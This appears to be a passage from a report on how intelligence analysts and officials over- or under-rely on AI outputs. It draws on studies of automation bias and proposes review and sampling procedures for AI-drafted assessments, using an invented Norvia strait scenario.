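A system that passes the profile-swap test can still make mistakes, and whether they do harm depends on whether the reader notices them. An agency can test whether its staff notice mistakes, much as it tests software, but no agency seems to have published such results. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and from medicine.

### Analysts who edit and officials who read

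Analysts who edit an AI draft have the underlying reports and know how to read them. Their main risk is that the draft shapes their judgment too much before they start. If a model's draft on the Kessel Strait covers the two human sources but omits the patrol boats, an analyst may check every sentence and never consider the boats. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the influence of the first information a person sees. The Cipher Brief reports that CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-assisted insights.

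Officials usually have only a few minutes to read an assessment and cannot see the reports behind it. They are also supposed to trust finished intelligence, because questioning every confidence rating would keep them from making decisions. For them, over-reliance means giving a chatbot's unreviewed answer the trust that an analyst's judgement has earned, or assuming that nothing is happening in a country because the system sent nothing about it. Researchers call it an error of commission when someone acts on a wrong output, and an error of omission when someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

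Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct AI output. The research literature mostly calls over-reliance automation bias and under-reliance algorithm aversion. Both mistakes have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile system's automated identification, and crews' habit of defaulting to automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

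### Recording an answer before and after the AI's

To measure both mistakes, a researcher asks people a question, records their answer, shows them the AI's answer and lets them answer again. The questions need known answers, so an intelligence agency would use past cases that its participants do not remember.

In an invented example, analysts answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Alone they get 70 right, and the AI gets 80 right. After seeing the AI's answers, they drop 6 right answers for wrong ones and correct 11 wrong ones, so they finish with 75. If the analysts and the AI make their mistakes independently, the questions divide like this:

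| Analysts' first answer | AI's answer | Questions | Answers changed | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **17** | **75** |

The analysts over-relied on the AI in 6 of the 14 cases where they could have (43%) and under-relied on it in 13 of 24 (54%). Compared with the AI alone, they got 8 answers right that it would have got wrong and 13 wrong that it would have got right, so they finished with five fewer correct answers. Eliminating over-reliance would raise their total to 81, while eliminating under-reliance would raise it to 88. An agency that worried only about over-reliance would be addressing the smaller loss if all errors were equally serious, which they rarely are.

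The same six mistakes can be reported as 6% of all questions, 30% of the questions the AI got wrong, or 43% of the questions the AI got wrong and the analysts had initially got right. A company selling the system could honestly quote the 6% figure.

The six questions that both the analyst and the AI got wrong don't count as either mistake, because nobody changed an answer. But an analyst whose error the AI has confirmed may become more certain and stop looking, so the test should record confidence too. It also needs a group that answers twice without any advice, since people sometimes change their minds on a second look.

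One analyst has only 14 opportunities to over-rely in 100 questions, so that analyst's 43% rate would typically vary by 13 points through chance. Pooling results from 20 analysts reduces this to about 3 points. Over-reliance becomes harder to measure as the AI improves. If the AI were right 98 times in 100, each analyst would have only one or two opportunities to over-rely, and the agency would learn almost nothing about how well its staff catch errors.

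Intelligence judgements are usually probabilities, so researchers can measure reliance by how far a person moves towards the advice. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that Norvia will close the strait, reads a chatbot's answer of 65% and settles on 50%. The minister moved 20 of the 35 points, or 57% of the way. Whether that is too far depends on how good the 65% was. Measured by the Brier score, the minister's error falls from 0.49 to 0.25 if the strait closes and rises from 0.09 to 0.25 if it stays open. Researchers need the average over many questions to tell whether the advice helped.

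### Aircraft, the public and West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn used this before-and-after design with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. They ran the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, and published the results in a journal in 2024. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst and made it right or wrong at random.

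People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. But changing an answer isn't a mistake if the advice was right, so these rates measure how readily people follow AI more than how well they judge it.

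The 2026 follow-up addressed this by separating good advice from bad. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, the researchers found that cadets followed the AI's advice in 8.3% of the easier rounds in which it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

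Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI probably help, though they say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. The cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds and the civilians 52%, which is about chance for a two-way choice. People who cannot do a task have little reason to stick to their first answer, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove that difference. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit.

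The study's figure for under-reliance is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. The civilian total of 1,592 rounds is close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9, or 1,560), so it seems to include rounds in which people already agreed with the AI. These people had no reason to change their answers, and the method would have counted them as rejecting the advice.

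Participants changed their answers about as often for an AI adviser as for a human one. The cadets did so 6.5% of the time for AI and 6.1% for a human analyst, and the civilians 12.1% and 11.1%. Much of what these experiments call automation bias may therefore be deference to advice in general, which human analysts and briefers receive too. The experiments also measured only errors of commission, whereas a system that picks a minister's reading would probably cause more errors of omission.

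### Doctors using AI

Researchers have studied doctors' use of language models far more than analysts' use. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions for medical teams, summarises the main trials. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer, and did not automatically beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues gave doctors the AI's opinion either before or after the doctors had formed their own. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but again did not automatically beat the AI alone.

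These results resemble the invented example in which analysts ended with a score of 75 when the AI scored 80. They suggest that doctors often discard good advice, but average scores cannot show how much bad advice they also accept. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both higher accuracy and false reliance.

Two pathology studies counted how often experts changed their answers after seeing an AI's advice. Their AI analysed images of tissue and was not a language model, but the experts still had to decide whether to accept its advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed 67 answers to match the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, a net loss of nine correct answers. Time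 pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The AI in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) was much more accurate and was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Improvements outnumbered losses, and the pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer that spoiled their own in just 12 cases. That sounds negligible until one counts only the cases in which the AI was wrong:

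| Group | Wrong AI answers adopted, as a share of all AI-assisted cases | As a share of cases where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented analysts | 6% | 30% |
| Young civilians, aircraft | 9.0% | 18.2% (adjusted) |
| West Point cadets, aircraft | 3.9% | 8.3% (adjusted) |
| Lung pathologists | 0.2% | 10% |

When given a wrong answer, the pathologists were about as likely as the cadets to adopt it, but they were given very few. Accuracy can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

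Intelligence analysts may find it harder than doctors to learn when to trust an AI tool. A biopsy can settle a diagnosis within days, but an analyst may wait months to find out whether a judgement was right, and some judgements are never confirmed or refuted. Analysts also edit whole texts, where a wrong emphasis is harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis.

### How British officials reacted to AI in intelligence

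Officials judge intelligence without doing the underlying work, so experiments on task performance reveal little about them. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public study of how senior officials respond to "AI-enriched intelligence", the researchers' term for insights that come partly or wholly from machine learning, including language models. The researchers work with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study.

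Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other government officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise on election security for 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies. The officials responded to assessments based on the invented output of a classifier, a program that sorts material into categories.

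The officials examined the AI-enriched intelligence much more closely than they would other sources. All were uncomfortable with outputs that nobody could interpret, and they wanted open or secret sources to corroborate them. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have let it trigger an investigation, but did not think it could justify high-stakes action by itself. A minority asked how developers had trained and evaluated the system and where it had been used before. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

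This could be under-reliance or sensible caution. The exercise cannot distinguish the two because it had no correct answer to compare with the officials' decisions. Hughes and colleagues also warn that the participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. A minister reading a tablet between meetings, with no researcher present and AI mentioned in one line, may be much less demanding.

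Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. That would save time, but over-reliance might also begin at that point. An agency could recognise the change only if it had measured officials' reliance beforehand.

### What to tell officials about AI and uncertainty

The CETaS study recommends that agencies decide case by case whether to tell officials that AI contributed to an assessment. If software only helped to corroborate one source, mentioning it would add clutter. Describing a tool in detail could also lead officials to give its output more weight than other evidence. But if an error in the AI's output would invalidate the assessment, the official has good reason to know that AI was used. Participants generally agreed that most final products need only state that AI was used, because the analyst remains responsible for examining its error rates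 and allowing for them in the judgement. The study also recommends that PHIA, which maintains Britain's analytic standards, set the threshold for disclosure and agree standard wording.

Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the uncertainty in stages. Suppose a classifier flags 50 satellite images as showing Norvian patrol boats leaving port, and 40 of them really do. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are right, is 80%. If the collection contains 60 such images, its recall, the share it found, is about 67%. The analyst would condense these figures and information about the training data into two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its consistency over time, and then combine those into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help determine the probability term and the confidence statement in the assessment, and the official would see only the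 term and the statement.

A single combined rating fits the way British assessments already work, but it doesn't show which kind of error to expect, which some officials need to know. The commander needs the recall figure, and the trade official needs the precision figure. The study proposes a layered product, with a main text that anyone can follow and technical details, perhaps in an annex, for officials who ask. The commander may not know to ask, so an analyst who knows that the classifier misses a third of departures should say so in the main text.

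The remaining recommendations concern training and assurance:

- The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need.
- Officials and their staff should have basic briefings on AI and on how agencies check it.
- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI-enriched intelligence.
- A formal programme should set minimum standards for AI systems, while each organisation tests whether a system suits a particular problem.

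One interviewee thought a report had failed if reading it took any skill. The proposed briefings imply that readers will need some skill anyway. According to Hughes and colleagues, the Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Boris Johnson had struggled to understand key statistics as prime minister.

They also count avoiding AI as a risk. An agency that refuses to use it may miss patterns in data that no human team could read, and so fail to meet the British standard that analysis should be comprehensive. Before-and-after tests of individuals would not detect this under-reliance by a whole institution.

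### Losing the skill to check

People can catch an AI's mistakes only if they could have done the work themselves, and that ability may fade with disuse. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI.

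The doctors' detection rate fell quickly, by about a fifth. But the study was observational and compared different patients in different months, and the doctors may have been busier in the second period. The result also doesn't transfer easily to intelligence, because spotting a growth on a screen is a fast visual task that a doctor repeats many times a day, whereas weighing two contradictory reports is slow and varied. Analysts might lose this skill more slowly than the doctors lost theirs, or lose it without anyone noticing because their agency has no equivalent of a detection rate.

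*Judgment Under tempo*, a September 2026 essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives a reason to expect the second outcome. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, writes about digital systems in general. He argues that platforms that reward speed and easily readable products gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or to hold back when the evidence is thin. He says nobody intends this and that the pressures "rarely manifest as immediate error". He wants analysts to choose their posture explicitly.

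If Edmondson is right, a one-afternoon test of reliance would miss the problem. An agency would have to test the same analysts every year on comparable questions, without AI, to see whether their scores fell. It could also track how often they open the original reports behind a draft. Starting before most staff use AI would provide a baseline that the agency could not reconstruct later.

### Which countermeasures have measured effects

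People who form their own judgement first should be less vulnerable to anchoring, and experiments partly support this. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues compared two ways of showing AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. So the method reduces over-reliance partly by increasing under-reliance, which can lower overall accuracy. If judging first made the invented analysts drop only 3 right answers instead of 6, but also correct only 6 wrong ones instead of 11, they would finish with 73 right answers, two fewer than before.

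Analysts should probably make their own judgement before opening the AI's draft. If they wrote down their key judgement and its probability in a few lines, the agency would have a record to score later, and they would see exactly where they and the AI disagree. Ministers are unlikely to tolerate having to guess before a chatbot answers, and their guesses would go into a log that already reveals too much about their intentions.

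Seeded errors are mistakes that an agency inserts deliberately to see who catches them. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert. Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate tools suggests that seeding might work for AI drafts, and it would make up for having too few real errors to test people on. No published trial seems to have measured its effect on intelligence analysts. The agency must keep seeded drafts out of real production and reveal each error straight afterwards, because a false claim about patrol boats could otherwise reach a minister. For the same reason, it should not seed errors in answers to officials.

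The effect of labels depends on their content. Kahn and colleagues' experiment in effect labelled advice as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and this changed answers by a point or less. Information about testing mattered more to the cadets, who changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" and 4.6% when it was still being tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random whatever the label, so following the label could not have improved accuracy. An agency would need to show that its labels match real differences in reliability. A general warning that AI can make mistakes may reduce trust in everything, as the research on disclosing AI authorship suggests.

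Explanations have been less effective at preventing over-reliance than their popularity suggests. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, say that the most effective designs prompt people to verify an output independently. A citation in a chatbot's answer therefore helps only if the official or an aide opens the source.

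Training is the most common recommendation, but the evidence for it is weak. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received error-free advice from a language model scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%. Training did not prevent the damage, though it may have reduced it; the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that the basic briefings CETaS recommends might move a minister who knows nothing about AI from the cautious end of the curve to its peak after a one-hour session. This is speculative, since the survey compared different people and did not train anyone.

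An agency could compare some of these measures itself in a few weeks. It could give each of 40 analysts 20 past questions with AI drafts, four of which contain a wrong judgement, and have half the analysts write their own judgement before seeing the draft. Each group would review 80 wrong drafts in total. If judging first cut the share they accepted from 40% to 20%, the difference would be nearly three times what chance would typically produce, or somewhat less because each analyst's answers tend to resemble one another. The agency would also have to count how many of the 16 correct drafts each analyst rejected. Ministers will not take such a test, but their private secretaries and retired officials might.

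## Reviewing and approving an assessment that AI has written

Tests of a system and its users measure average performance, so somebody still has to decide whether a particular assessment is good enough to send to a minister. An agency that lets AI write assessments will face that decision far more often. In April 2026 the CIA disclosed that AI had already written a report.

### What the CIA disclosed in April 2026

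On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told an SCSP event in Washington that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he also said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and would put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. The coworkers would help draft key judgements and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, and he expected them on every analytic platform within a couple of years. He said officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

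Descriptions of the CIA's report grew bolder as the story spread. Politico's account, which appears in Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), called it the agency's first "autonomous" report. The Decoder's summary of that account, *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, called it "fully autonomous". Eight days after the speech, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) opened by describing it as "written without human involvement", though a later sentence says only that it may have been the first of its kind. The event's hosts called it "AI-assisted" in SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*. None of these accounts quotes Ellis using any of these descriptions.

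Somebody at the CIA presumably chose the question, gave the system its documents and read the result, so "without human involvement" may mean only that nobody wrote the sentences. The report may not have been an assessment either. LegalTech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a technologist's enthusiastic account of the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs human sources. That directorate's reports normally pass on what a source said. If that is right, the AI may have written up raw reporting without judging anything, which is a much smaller step. The other accounts of the speech do not mention the directorate, the report's subject or sources, the model, who checked the report or whether any official outside the CIA read it.

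The CIA's leaders have said repeatedly that people will stay in charge. Ellis said the agency would make sure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". In June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, promised to take "smart risks" with AI but added that good intelligence will always need good judgement, according to the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026). By 8 September, MeriTalk reported, Ellis was saying that officers already had advanced models. As recently as 2024, SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis*, written with ASPI after workshops in Washington and Canberra, found managers in both countries banning generative AI or confining it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents.

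Neither man said in these speeches which decisions count as key or who signs. Whoever designs a review procedure has to answer four open questions that The Cipher Brief attributes to Ellis: how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis, how much confidence to place in a machine's insights, how to tell AI synthesis from human judgement, and which standards should govern AI-written text in finished intelligence.

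### Machine-made products at the geospatial agency

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and makes maps for the US government, may have gone further than the CIA. A Cipher Brief essay says, in a passage about this kind of work, that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". It does not name the agency as their producer, and it gives no example, figure or source.

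The 2024 report by SCSP and ASPI mentions two of the agency's projects that suggest what such products could be. One uses AI to make maps in near real time, in partnership with the company Impact Observatory. The other is an automated system for processing maritime material.

Little human involvement may be defensible if the products are maps and counts, because the agency can measure how often the software is wrong. If the software counts patrol boats in Norvian harbours, for example, the agency can have people count the boats in a thousand of the same images and print the software's error rate on the product. It cannot check an assessment such as "Norvia will likely close the Kessel Strait" against the outcome until the end of March.

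An agency that lets machine-made products go out unread should restrict them to fixed fields, such as place, time, number and error rate, with no free text. Otherwise, a judgement could go out through a process meant only for counts. A model that writes captions could easily add "preparing to sail" to "four patrol boats in port", which would turn a count into a judgement about intentions.

### What an expert adds to a machine's draft

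*AI and Expertise*, a September 2026 essay by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Officials cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect an adversary's missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. An agency that has a model write its assessments delegates the interpretation again, and the official may not know it.

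*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a general framework from Google DeepMind for handing tasks to AI agents, treats delegation as a series of decisions that includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. An agency can have a model draft an assessment, and even give it some authority over what to include. But a minister cannot hold a model to account, so whoever approves the draft has to know enough about the work to answer for it. A competent copy-editor could approve the prose, but the review also needs at least four things that only somebody who knows the subject is likely to supply.

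The analyst's most practical advantage over the model is access. The file on the Kessel Strait shows that neither human source has reported since 10 January. A model can notice the gap, but an analyst can telephone the officer who handles the sources and ask whether, for example, one is on holiday or has been arrested. Part of this advantage is administrative and will shrink if agencies let models see more files and send queries to collectors. It will probably last longest for the most sensitive sources, whose handlers write down as little as they can.

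Deception is harder to detect. Fortune (2024) described generative AI as "anything but tailor-made for a dangerous trade steeped in deception". Models have improved enormously since, but part of the problem is that a model works from text that a foreign service may have wanted the agency to read. An analyst who has followed Norvia for ten years may know that both sources came through the same intermediary, which makes their agreement worth much less. Human experts are not reliable either, as the 2002 estimate on Iraq showed, so an agency would have to test whether a given analyst detects deception better than a given model.

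Experts also challenge the question itself. A model asked whether Norvia will close the strait will estimate the chance of a closure. A shipping expert might point out that Norvia could get most of what it wants without a closure, by inspecting every tenth ship until insurers raise their prices. Editing the draft would not add this point, because every sentence in it answers the original question. Before opening the draft, a reviewer should therefore write down what the official needs to know.

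Finally, relying on AI drafts can weaken dissent. Norvia's naval specialists disagree with their colleagues and will defend their view in a meeting. Nobody will defend an objection that a model wrote on request, or come back in February with new evidence for it. If every office drafts with the same model, there may also be fewer real disagreements to record, since analysts who start from the same text are likely to reach similar judgments.

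However, the report by SCSP and ASPI notes that people who collate evidence by hand are likely to overlook an important piece, perhaps one that contradicts their argument, whereas a model can hold much more material at once. This suggests that the model should read everything and the reviewer should spend little time on what the model already does well.

### When an expert's edit makes a forecast worse

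None of these contributions proves that an edited probability will be more accurate than the model's original. Doctors who had GPT-4's help did not automatically beat GPT-4 alone, though they presumably thought their departures from its advice were improvements. In studies of office workers from 2022 and 2023 that McMahon cites, AI raised the performance of some, but others did worse on tasks it handled badly, and many let its judgement replace their own. No intelligence agency seems to have published a trial comparing estimates of the same events by a model, by analysts, and by analysts using the model.

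Arithmetic can at least show when combining a person's forecast with a model's should help. Suppose an agency gets separate probabilities from a model and an analyst and publishes the average. The Brier score, where lower is better, then follows a simple rule:

score of the average = average of the two scores − (gap between the forecasts)² ÷ 4

Suppose the model scores 0.15 over many questions and the analyst scores 0.19, which is somewhat worse. If their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average of the two forecasts scores 0.17 − 0.01 = 0.16, and the agency would have done better to publish the model's figure unchanged. If they typically differ by 35 points, the average scores 0.17 − 0.03 = 0.14, which beats both of them. A slightly less accurate analyst who mostly follows the model therefore only adds noise, while one who often disagrees sharply and still scores nearly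 as well must have information that the model lacks.

So edits are most likely to help when they bring in new information, such as a telephone call about a silent source, and most likely to hurt when they are small and cautious. If a review meeting lowers 70% to 60% because 70% made somebody uncomfortable, and 70% was right, the change worsens the score by 0.01 on average. The agency would need about 340 such questions with known outcomes to distinguish that loss from chance, so nobody will notice it in ordinary work. The only remedy is to store the model's probability, the analyst's own and the published one for every judgement, and to score all three.

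Until those scores exist, a sensible rule is that a reviewer may change the model's probability only by writing down a reason other than a feeling that it is too high or too low, such as a source the model did not have, a report it misread or a question it misunderstood. The rule would also make it harder for a superior to get the figure changed for other reasons. If the model beat analysts on some class of events over several hundred scored questions, the agency ought to make the model's figure the default for that class and print the analyst's disagreement as a dissent, though many analysts would hate this.

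The model's record has limits as a basis for approving its assessments. Agencies can score a model only on questions that resolve clearly, which are probably the easier ones. A good record on elections and commodity prices may not carry over to a decision that four people in Norvia will make in private. A foreign intelligence service that learns how much an agency relies on a model also has a reason to feed it misleading information. And an assessment needs more than an accurate probability, because a minister told "65%" will ask why, and what would change it.

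### Six steps from draft to signature

Suppose a model produces this draft for the Norvia case:

> Norvia will very likely close the Kessel Strait by the end of March. Several well-placed sources report that preparations are complete. We have high confidence in this judgement.

An assessment written by AI reads exactly like finished intelligence. SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication, describes this as a problem because there is no analyst for a reviewer to question. When a person writes an assessment, a reviewer can ask which source supports a claim, how the analyst graded it and which explanation the analyst rejected. American agencies have to run programmes that evaluate their products against the tradecraft standards, and those programmes depend on having somebody to ask.

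A reviewer who goes to the files finds this:

| In the draft | In the files |
|---|---|
| "Several well-placed sources" | Two sources with good access, both silent since 10 January |
| "Preparations are complete" | One source said the navy had cancelled leave; the model inferred the rest |
| "Very likely" | No estimate by any analyst; the phrase means 80–95% in American usage and is not on the British scale |
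| "High confidence" | No reason given |
| Nothing | Norvia imports its own fuel through the strait, and naval analysts think a closure unlikely |

The six steps below would take the draft from there to approval. The times are guesses for a short assessment and add up to 90 minutes.

1. Trace each judgement to its sources (25 minutes). The reviewer splits the draft into single claims, opens the report behind each one, and marks the claim as reported, inferred or unsupported. A list of sources at the end is no substitute, because it does not show which claim rests on which report. Another analyst should be able to follow the citations and arrive at the same finding.
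2. Regrade the sources (20 minutes). The reviewer judges each source's access, motive and age before looking at the model's description of it, checks whether sources that agree have a common origin, and contacts the collectors about anything odd.
3. Write an alternative (20 minutes). Here it might be that Norvia is threatening a closure to win a concession over transit fees. The reviewer then asks what the files should contain if that were true. A government that really meant to close its own supply route would probably stockpile fuel first, so if nobody has looked at Norvia's fuel stocks, that becomes a request to the collectors.
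4. Check probability and confidence (10 minutes). The probability term has to match the range the evidence supports, and the confidence level needs its own sentence with a reason.
5. Record the changes (10 minutes). The provenance record keeps the model's draft, the final text, each substantial edit and the reason for it.
6. Sign (5 minutes). A named person states that they have opened the sources for every key judgement and could defend the assessment without the draft. Rejecting the draft has to be as easy as approving it.

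After this, the draft would look much like the shared core that the minister, the trade official and the commander received, with the word "likely", a moderate confidence rating and the naval dissent.

SC Media points out that readers could verify some of this themselves if the product gave a source for each claim, stated the basis for the confidence level, and marked what the system retrieved and what it inferred. But while a reader can see that a log of alternatives exists, they cannot tell whether its author considered the right alternatives or weighed them honestly. The log is therefore the part of the review that a hurried reviewer can most easily fake, and the part that supervisors should read when they audit.

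The review procedure depends on when the reviewer forms a judgement. In 2024 McMahon proposed adding a passage to the American directive to make clear that analysts who use generative AI remain accountable. Under his wording, they "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. But it does not say when they must form that judgement, and an analyst who reads the model's draft first may sincerely believe that its conclusion was their own all along. Writing the judgement down before reading the draft would guard against anchoring and leave a record that the analyst formed it independently.

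McMahon also noticed a limit to what anyone can sign for. The directive already requires analysts to describe their methods, which could include noting the use of AI, but an analyst may not know that software translated the intercept or picked out the reports several stages earlier. His passage therefore covers only the analyst's assessments and judgements, not the data that machines may have processed beforehand. This is reasonable, but an error in translation can still overturn a judgement. The provenance record should list those earlier tools automatically, so that the reviewer at least knows to ask about them.

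He suggested a "pre-mortem" with two committees as a low-effort way to find such weaknesses before they matter. One committee writes scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool to assess a flashpoint, and the other works out how the tool could contribute to a failure. For the Kessel Strait, someone on the second committee would probably point out that a model could treat two sources as current when they had stopped reporting.

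Software can take over some of the work. The coworkers that Ellis described would compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, and a program can detect that a confidence statement is missing or that "very likely" is not a British term. It is much less clear that a program can tell whether "moderate" confidence is deserved. The report by SCSP and ASPI recommended automating parts of the analysts' workflow and singled out review as a stage with much human redundancy. That seems right about the layers of managers who polish prose, which Gomez blames for leaving assessments out of date. But the tracing and regrading are not redundant, because nobody else in the chain repeats them once AI has written the draft.

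Ninety minutes will seem slow to a customer. The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical commander or ambassador who questions an AI system, tests an assumption against other scenarios and gets a validated assessment in the half hour before meeting a foreign counterpart. New judgements cannot go through the six steps in that time. The ambassador can get judgements that somebody signed earlier, each marked with the time of signing, and a more tentative answer from the duty analyst to anything new.

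Managers should also watch for reviewers who approve drafts without checking them. If an office has approved 300 drafts in a row, either the model is extraordinarily good or the office has this problem. The record shows how long each approval took and how many sources the reviewer opened, and managers could settle the question by sending reviewers drafts with deliberate errors.

### Checking 1,200 versions a day

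The six steps produce one approved assessment, which is then tailored into many versions. If an agency issues 30 assessments a day and adapts each for 40 officials, it produces 1,200 versions. Reading them all at ten minutes each takes 200 hours, or the full working day of 25 people, on top of the 45 hours that reviewers need for the original 30 assessments.

Reviewers could save time by reading only a sample. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 versions contain a serious error, such as a missing dissent. A 5% sample is 60 versions and takes ten hours to read. Each faulty version has a 95% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. On an average day, the sample includes only 0.6 of the 12 faulty versions, and the others go out. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, reviewers would have to read about 265 versions, which takes 44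 hours.

A sample with no errors is not very reassuring either. If nearly 60 of the 1,200 versions were faulty, a reviewer who checked 60 would still find no errors about one day in 20.

Sampling is better for learning about the system than for protecting that day's readers, because errors often share a cause. If the template for audio versions drops the sentence stating confidence, a reviewer who finds one faulty recording in the sample can find all the others, and the agency can fix the template.

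Most of the protection has to come from how the agency divides the work between people and software. An error in the shared core misleads all 40 officials, while an error in a version misleads only one, so one faulty core among the 30 would do more than three times as much damage as the 12 faulty versions together. The 45 hours on the underlying assessments should therefore be the last thing the agency cuts, and each approach in the table below includes them.

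The table rests on invented but plausible assumptions. Eight of the 12 errors change the shared core, and the software that compares versions with the core catches all eight. It also wrongly flags 52 sound versions, so reviewers have 60 to check. The other four errors are in sentences added for a particular reader, which the software cannot judge. A person who reads such a sentence spots the error four times in five.

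| What people read each day | Hours | Faulty versions that still go out |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 assessments and all 1,200 versions | 245 | 0.8 |
| The 30 assessments and the flagged versions | 55 | 4 |
| The same, plus every version of the six riskiest assessments and 5% of the others | 103 | 3.2 |
| The 30 assessments, the flagged versions and 150 reusable passages | 80 | 0.8 |

Full review takes more than four times as much work as reading only the assessments and the flags, and it probably performs worse than the table suggests, because people are bad at spotting rare errors. With 12 serious errors a day spread across 25 reviewers, each reviewer would see one about every two days and read nearly a hundred versions in between.

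Reviewing the core and relying on automatic checks takes little effort, but the four errors this misses are of the most insidious kind, such as the remark, included only in the minister's version, that Norvia has bluffed before.

Review by risk is meant to protect the six assessments that matter most, perhaps those on the use of force or those resting on a single human source. Among these, it leaves only about 0.2 faulty versions a day, compared with 0.8 under automatic checks alone. The table shows that it nearly doubles the hours and stops less than one further error overall, but a minister deciding whether to send a frigate would think fewer errors in the most important assessments worth the extra hours.

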